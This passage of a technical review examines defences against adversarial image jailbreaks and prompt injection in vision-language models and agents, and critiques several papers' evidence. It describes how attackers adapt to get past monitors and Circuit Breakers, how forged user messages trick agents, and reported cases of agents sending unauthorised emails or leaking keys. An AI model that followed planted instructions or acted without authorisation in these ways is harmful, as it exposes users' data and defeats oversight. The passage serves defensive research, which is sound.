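They conclude that adversarial training on image-text pairs matters more than scale alone. Their comparison does not isolate that factor, because their example of training on images alone, the ViT-B/16, is a smaller model trained on far less data. They tested no large encoder trained on images alone. Developers can still rely on the ranking to choose an encoder, even if they don't accept this explanation for it.

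Malik and colleagues also tried training LLaVA's projection and language model on attacked images. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under their strongest attack at zero. The language model apparently can't recover information that a fragile encoder has lost. The same training did help with AdvXLCLIP-L, as the last row shows.

### Size, resolution and prompt wording

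In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary design choices make models more robust without adversarial training. They ran 100 steps of APGD at 8/255 on 1,000 examples per task.

- **Encoder.** CLIP's caption score fell from 116.4 to 6.3, and that of SigLIP, a similar encoder, from 118.7 to 7.3. Two other encoders ended below 3.
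- **Resolution.** Raising CLIP's input from 224 to 336 pixels a side lifted the attacked score from 6.3 to 12.5. Raising SigLIP's from 224 to 384 lowered it from 7.3 to 6.9.
- **Language model.** Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered the attacked caption score from 12.5 to 7.0 but raised accuracy on one set of questions from 15.7% to 23.1%.
- **Two encoders.** In a model that combined CLIP with DINOv2, they altered only the image that DINOv2 received. The score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0, although CLIP saw the clean picture. With SigLIP as the partner, it fell from 125.9 to 25.2.

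None of these choices replaces adversarial training. The last result is the most surprising, because one might expect a second, unattacked encoder to correct the first.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues had more success with a text-side defence. Captions improved substantially when the prompt mentioned that the image might have been altered, or when it began with a random string. They attribute the random string's effect to the model attending more closely to its inputs. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had fitted the perturbation to the original wording, so any change of wording made it less effective. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger attack, the new wording brought only marginal gains on ordinary LLaVA.

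### Circuit Breakers under image attack

A defence that acts deeper in the model might not depend on whether an image or text prompted the harmful answer. Circuit Breakers trains the model to redirect the internal states that lead to harmful answers. Let h be an internal vector of the model in training and h₀ the same vector in the original model. On harmful text, training minimises max(cos(h, h₀), 0), which reaches zero once the two vectors are perpendicular. On ordinary text, it minimises ‖h − h₀‖ to preserve normal behaviour. If h₀ is (1, 0) for a harmful answer, moving h to (0, 1) reduces the first term to zero, and the later layers no longer receive the state that the original model would have used to continue the answer.

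Rando and colleagues applied Circuit Breakers to Chameleon-7B, training on text alone, then optimised new attacks on the protected model. With a separate image for each request, the success rates of their two image attacks fell from 71.3% to 0.0% and from 70.0% to 3.8%. GCG's success rate fell from 63.8% to 10.0%. Training on text protected this model against image attacks, perhaps because images and text pass through the same layers as tokens.

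The reported results suggest that the image attack was weaker than it could have been. One image optimised on 20 other requests succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for images optimised for each request individually. An attacker could reuse the general image, so the 3.8% figure understates the risk. The image attacks also targeted only the model's output, not the internal states that Circuit Breakers redirects. In text, Circuit Breakers failed completely once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack, and adding image input does not block that attack.

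The protected model also often produced gibberish. The automatic judge mistook some of it for harmful answers, so Rando and colleagues did not count answers with more than 15 special characters as successful attacks. They say the defence often makes models unusable, so some of the measured protection may come from the model no longer working.

### Watching and restoring attention to the system prompt

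In *Seeing No Evil* (April 2026), Li, Ren and Zhu described jailbreak images that draw a model's attention from its system prompt and role markers towards the image. They tested two defences on Qwen-VL, using 50 harmful requests and an image with a perturbation budget of 32/255.

Attention monitoring divides the attention on the system prompt by the attention on the image and flags the input if the ratio is below 0.15. The reported attack success rate stayed at 88%, but that figure counts jailbreaks before any filtering, so it does not measure how many the monitor caught. Li and colleagues say only that detection was limited because attention often stayed within the normal range.

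Their measurements on LLaVA-1.5 suggest that a monitor of this kind could also miss a simpler attack altogether. The average ratio was 3.8 on clean inputs and 0.08 under their attack, a drop the monitor should flag easily. Under an older jailbreak image that does not target attention, the ratio was still 3.8, yet that attack succeeded 56.5% of the time. For the older attack, the percentage changes printed beside these averages do not match them.

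Attention steering adds a constant b to the attention score of every system-prompt token before the softmax. This is the same operation as the source gates, but it strengthens trusted text instead of weakening untrusted text. Setting b to 0.5, 1 and 2 multiplies the unnormalised weights of these tokens by 1.6, 2.7 and 7.4. The attack succeeded 76% of the time at b = 0.5, 84% at b = 1 and 26% at b = 2.

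With 50 requests, the difference between 76% and 84% is four answers and may well be chance, but the drop to 26% is too large to explain that way. Li and colleagues take the drop as proof that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak, since the image had not changed. It is good evidence that attention matters, but b = 2 also shortened the model's answers. Li and colleagues did not test ordinary requests, so some of the drop may come from the model answering everything less well.

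Neither defence was tested against an adaptive attacker. The paper promises such a test, but it uses the same image throughout, optimised without either defence. An attacker who knew about steering could include b in the computation and try to push the system prompt's scores down by another 2 points relative to the image. The fixed image was also fragile. In a separate test on Qwen-VL, saving it as a high-quality JPEG cut its success rate from 92% to 6%, a larger drop than steering achieved.

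### Role labels and gates on image tokens

The experiments on role vectors, rotated embeddings and source gates in the previous two sections used text models, so they provide no evidence about image tokens. The mechanisms would extend easily to images. In LLaVA, the image features occupy known positions, so the application could rotate those features or give them their own gate.

However, labelling an input as an image does not identify its source. A user's photo of their own handwritten instructions and a screenshot of a stranger's web page would need different labels, just as text from those two sources would.

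Pixels would also give an attacker finer control over the labelled vectors than text does. ASIDE rotates embeddings from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker who writes text can choose only among the rotated vectors of existing tokens. Image features vary almost continuously, so an attacker could search for an image whose features, after rotation, resemble the unrotated embeddings of an instruction. A gate avoids this problem because it depends only on the label, which pixels can't change. But an attacker can still try to outweigh the gate by raising the token's score, which may be easier to do by following the gradient through every pixel than by choosing words.

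## Whether one model can fully separate instructions from data

Role labels and attention gates make attacks succeed less often but do not stop all of them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a proof that no defence of this general kind can guarantee complete protection.

### The inseparability argument

The proof covers models that meet three conditions.

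1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text share one representation space. Every token goes through the same embedding table, and all positions take part in the same attention steps.
2. Nothing fixed in the architecture keeps the two apart. Delimiters don't count because an attacker can type them, and position encodings don't count because they record where a token is, not who wrote it.
3. Control decisions, such as whether to refuse, which tool to call or what to store in memory, come out of this shared computation.

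The property at issue allows control decisions to depend on what untrusted text means but not on how it is encoded. If an attacker appends meaningless tokens to an email, the assistant should make the same tool calls as it would without them. The requirement is weak because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would meet it. Pant and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement for a secure assistant.

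They first ask how well anyone could recover a token's source from its representation. Let P be the distribution of representations for trusted tokens and Q the one for untrusted tokens. If both kinds are equally common, the least possible error is

½(1 − TV(P, Q))

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

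The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of trusted and untrusted tokens is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the region that best separates them contains 99% of trusted tokens and 1% of untrusted ones. Then TV is 0.98 and the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − 0.98), or 1%. In a prompt with 1,000 tokens of each kind, the best possible rule would mislabel about 20.

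An attacker can do better than this average by choosing text whose representations fall in the trusted region. Pant and colleagues therefore add a version for whole sequences, in which the attacker picks Q to make TV as small as possible. If the attacker reduced TV to 0.5, the lowest possible error would be 25%. They expect TV to fall as the attacker searches longer, but do not prove that it will.

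Softmax weights are positive, so some untrusted content always enters the computation behind a control decision. Training covers only a finite number of the endless ways to word one meaning, so a model that behaves correctly in training may still fail on a new wording.

### Overlap at the input and deeper in the model

The raw embeddings of instructions and data are certain to overlap, because a word such as "the" has the same embedding in both. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the two token frequency distributions shared 51.7% of their probability. This share equals one minus the total variation distance, so anyone guessing the source of a single embedding without its context would be wrong at least 26% of the time.

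However, a model does not have to distinguish instructions from data using isolated embeddings. After the first attention step, a token's vector also reflects its surroundings, so the vector for "the" inside a data block can differ from the one outside it. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists in these deeper representations. They say their main result does not need this assumption, but their proof uses it for every layer after the embeddings.

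They support it by measuring a different quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, on Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer, which they interpret as substantial overlap. But this quantity cannot establish overlap. Two distributions that each sit at a single, different point do not overlap at all, yet their discrepancy is only about 0.89 under one common form of the measure.

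In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide better evidence that models mix up sources internally. They found that text that sounds like a user produces much the same internal signal as a user tag. To measure this signal, they wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's hidden states. Since only the tags differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then put real user messages inside tool tags. In four models, the probe still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role never more than 20%.

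This confusion predicts whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% for the planted commands that the probe scored as least user-like to 70% for those it scored as most user-like. Ye and colleagues also tested text that imitates a model's own reasoning. This succeeded in 61% of attempts on a set of harmful requests, but rewording the same arguments in another style cut the rate to 10%.

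Still, the formula concerns the best possible classifier, and a probe trained on neutral text may not be the best one. The tool tags also left some trace in the hidden states, which a better classifier might detect. The experiments show that these models rely heavily on style, but they don't rule out recovering the source.

### Rotations and soft gates

Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE from their theorem, which seems too generous. ASIDE's rotation does remove the overlap they proved exists, because "the" as data has a different embedding from "the" as an instruction. But they also require a label that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter. ASIDE rotates embeddings only once, at the input, and later layers need not preserve the difference or act on it. Four of the six rotated models described earlier still followed about half of the injections in the harder StruQ test. The argument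 about finite training also applies to these models unchanged.

Learned gates come closer to removing the second condition, because no wording can change the label that selects the gate. However, the gate's value is always above zero, so a high enough attention score can still outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues formally define their goal as no instruction-level influence from untrusted tokens, but a finite bias cannot guarantee that either.

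### A missing guarantee is not a failure rate

The proof's last step is also invalid, because the claim that training cannot guarantee the right decision on a new wording does not imply that the decision is wrong. A model that refused every tool call would make consistent tool decisions, although it would not be useful. The proof still supports the weaker claim that nobody can certify a model's behaviour on all wordings from its behaviour on a finite sample.

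That conclusion does not establish how often attacks succeed, which could be once in a billion attempts or once in two. Pant and colleagues accept this, and write that they rule out perfect prevention without claiming that all mitigation is futile. In their small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques, although the injected text changed the length and phrasing of some answers.

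### What the exempt designs give up

The theorem does not apply to models with separate encoders, hard attention masks or an external policy engine. These designs restrict where untrusted text can have an effect, which also limits what the assistant can do with that text.

With separate encoders, different networks process instructions and untrusted text, and a constrained interface connects them. The protection depends on how little the interface lets through. LLaVA has a separate encoder for images, but the image features join the words in one sequence, so an instruction planted in an image can still reach the language model. An interface that transmitted only a date would stop an instruction in an email from triggering a payment. But the assistant would learn nothing else from the email, and the attacker could still supply a false date.

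A hard mask sets the attention weight of untrusted tokens to exactly zero wherever the model computes a control decision. It must also block indirect routes. If the decision cannot attend to an email but can attend to a later template token that attends to the email, the email's content can still reach the decision. Once every route is blocked, the decision cannot depend on the email. Elsewhere in their proof, Pant and colleagues call a model that cannot use its untrusted input "functionally useless". A developer could mask only the part that chooses tool calls and leave the part that writes summaries unmasked, but the assistant could not then reply to an address it had found in a document.

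CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, puts the policy outside the model, so it is not an architectural defence in the sense used here. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an example of the dual-model pattern, which separates trusted control flow from untrusted data.

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, which reads the file, extracts the amount and the account, and sends the money.
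2. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the file and returns the values.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy that determines which sources may supply which values.

Text in the file cannot add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the file. The text can still change the account number, and the policy then has to block the change. A policy that rejects every value from outside would also reject the correct account number. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies are "temporally local", which makes rules about a whole sequence of actions hard to express.

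CaMeL's larger drawback is that it writes its program before reading any data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan after reading something, so this drawback has little effect on CaMeL's results there. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require such a revision, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but that is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks.

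One remedy is to write a plan with branches for everything that might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, with such plans, agents operating a computer through its screen kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. An attacker could no longer insert steps, but could trick the model that reads the screen into taking a branch that suited the attacker.

### When the data should be obeyed

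Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following the guide on its website. The guide lists three commands, and somebody has added a fourth that sends the user's passwords elsewhere. All four come from the same untrusted page, so a correct source label does not distinguish them. The agent has to follow commands from the page to install the program, but if it follows all of them, it also sends the passwords. CaMeL cannot write out the steps in advance because they are in the guide. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this kind of case and limit strict separation to content that is meant only as data.

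*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise based on authenticated sources. Before the task starts, a model that reads only trusted input, chiefly the user's request, decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as a payment recipient. A fixed program then checks every tool call that changes something. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from John about a code repository. A defence based on a fixed plan refused the first step because the plan did not include it. Another defence hid the email's contents, and the agent reported that it could not find any email from John. ROPE checked the sensitive values but let the agent read the email and complete the task.

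Hiding data can itself cause harm. When a user asked an agent to send access keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox, the defence that masks data led the agent to invent an address and send the keys there.

With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and attack success fell from 49.6% to 0.3%. Three of ROPE's five developers also worked on AgentDyn, so a test on other people's tasks would be useful. Ma and colleagues prove that if a value appears only in text an attacker could write, it never reaches an argument whose source ROPE restricts. They assume that the platform identifies senders correctly and that the developer has listed every dangerous argument.

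This helps only partly with the installation guide. ROPE treats an ordinary web page as one untrusted block, because anyone may have written part of it, and will not take a restricted value from it even if the user named the page. A digital signature would establish who published the guide, but not that the user would want every command in it. An injection can still steer the agent towards a harmful choice among permitted values.

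### When two situations look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, expect such cases to become more common as agents take on longer tasks. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, including who sends it, who receives it and under what authority. In one of their examples, the sender of an email requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and separating instructions from data does not settle that. The agent can therefore fail either by ignoring a true statement or by believing a false one.

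In their formal argument, two situations look identical to the agent. An action is appropriate in the first but harmful in the second, which an attacker has made to look like the first. If the agent acts with probability p, it carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so an agent that carries out the attack 10% of the time blocks the legitimate action 90% of the time.

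No change to the model's architecture can avoid this, because the model receives the same tokens with the same labels in both situations. But the theorem applies only if such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that every application has one. A verified signature or a question to the user can let the model tell the two situations apart.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, revising them after each failure, and got it to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67%. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The user had not authorised a message in any scenario, so an assistant that accepted authorisation only from the user's own words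 would have sent none. The system prompt also told the assistant not to ask before sending. These attacks exploited poor tracking of sources, which better separation of instructions from data could improve.

Existing training against injections did not reduce actions the user had not requested. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in 49.8% of cases when the message was neutral and 54.0% when it claimed authority. For Meta SecAlign, which had this training, the rates were 85.1% and 88.2%.

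Clearer user instructions did help. In another test, which involved no attacker, an email contained one request the user had authorised and one the user had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

### The value of partial separation

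Many tasks, such as summarising a document or extracting a date, can be done by a model that ignores every instruction in the text, provided it can still read the text. Shilov and colleagues applied Ye and colleagues' probes to GPT-OSS-20B and found that attention gates made the model recognise tool outputs much more reliably and represent injected commands as less like user input. This fits the fall in attack success described earlier.

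Pant and colleagues compare this problem with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overwrites a program's memory and the computer runs it as code. Developers contained these attacks over about three decades with a series of partial measures. Marking memory as non-executable stopped one technique, and attackers switched to reusing code already in memory, but the combined measures made attacks much harder.

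The value of a partial defence depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 10%, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 1%, reaching the same chance would take about 230 attempts. The extra attempts give a developer time to notice the attack and block the source. However, GPT-OSS-20B flagged fewer planted instructions with gates than without, so the developer would need another way to detect attacks.
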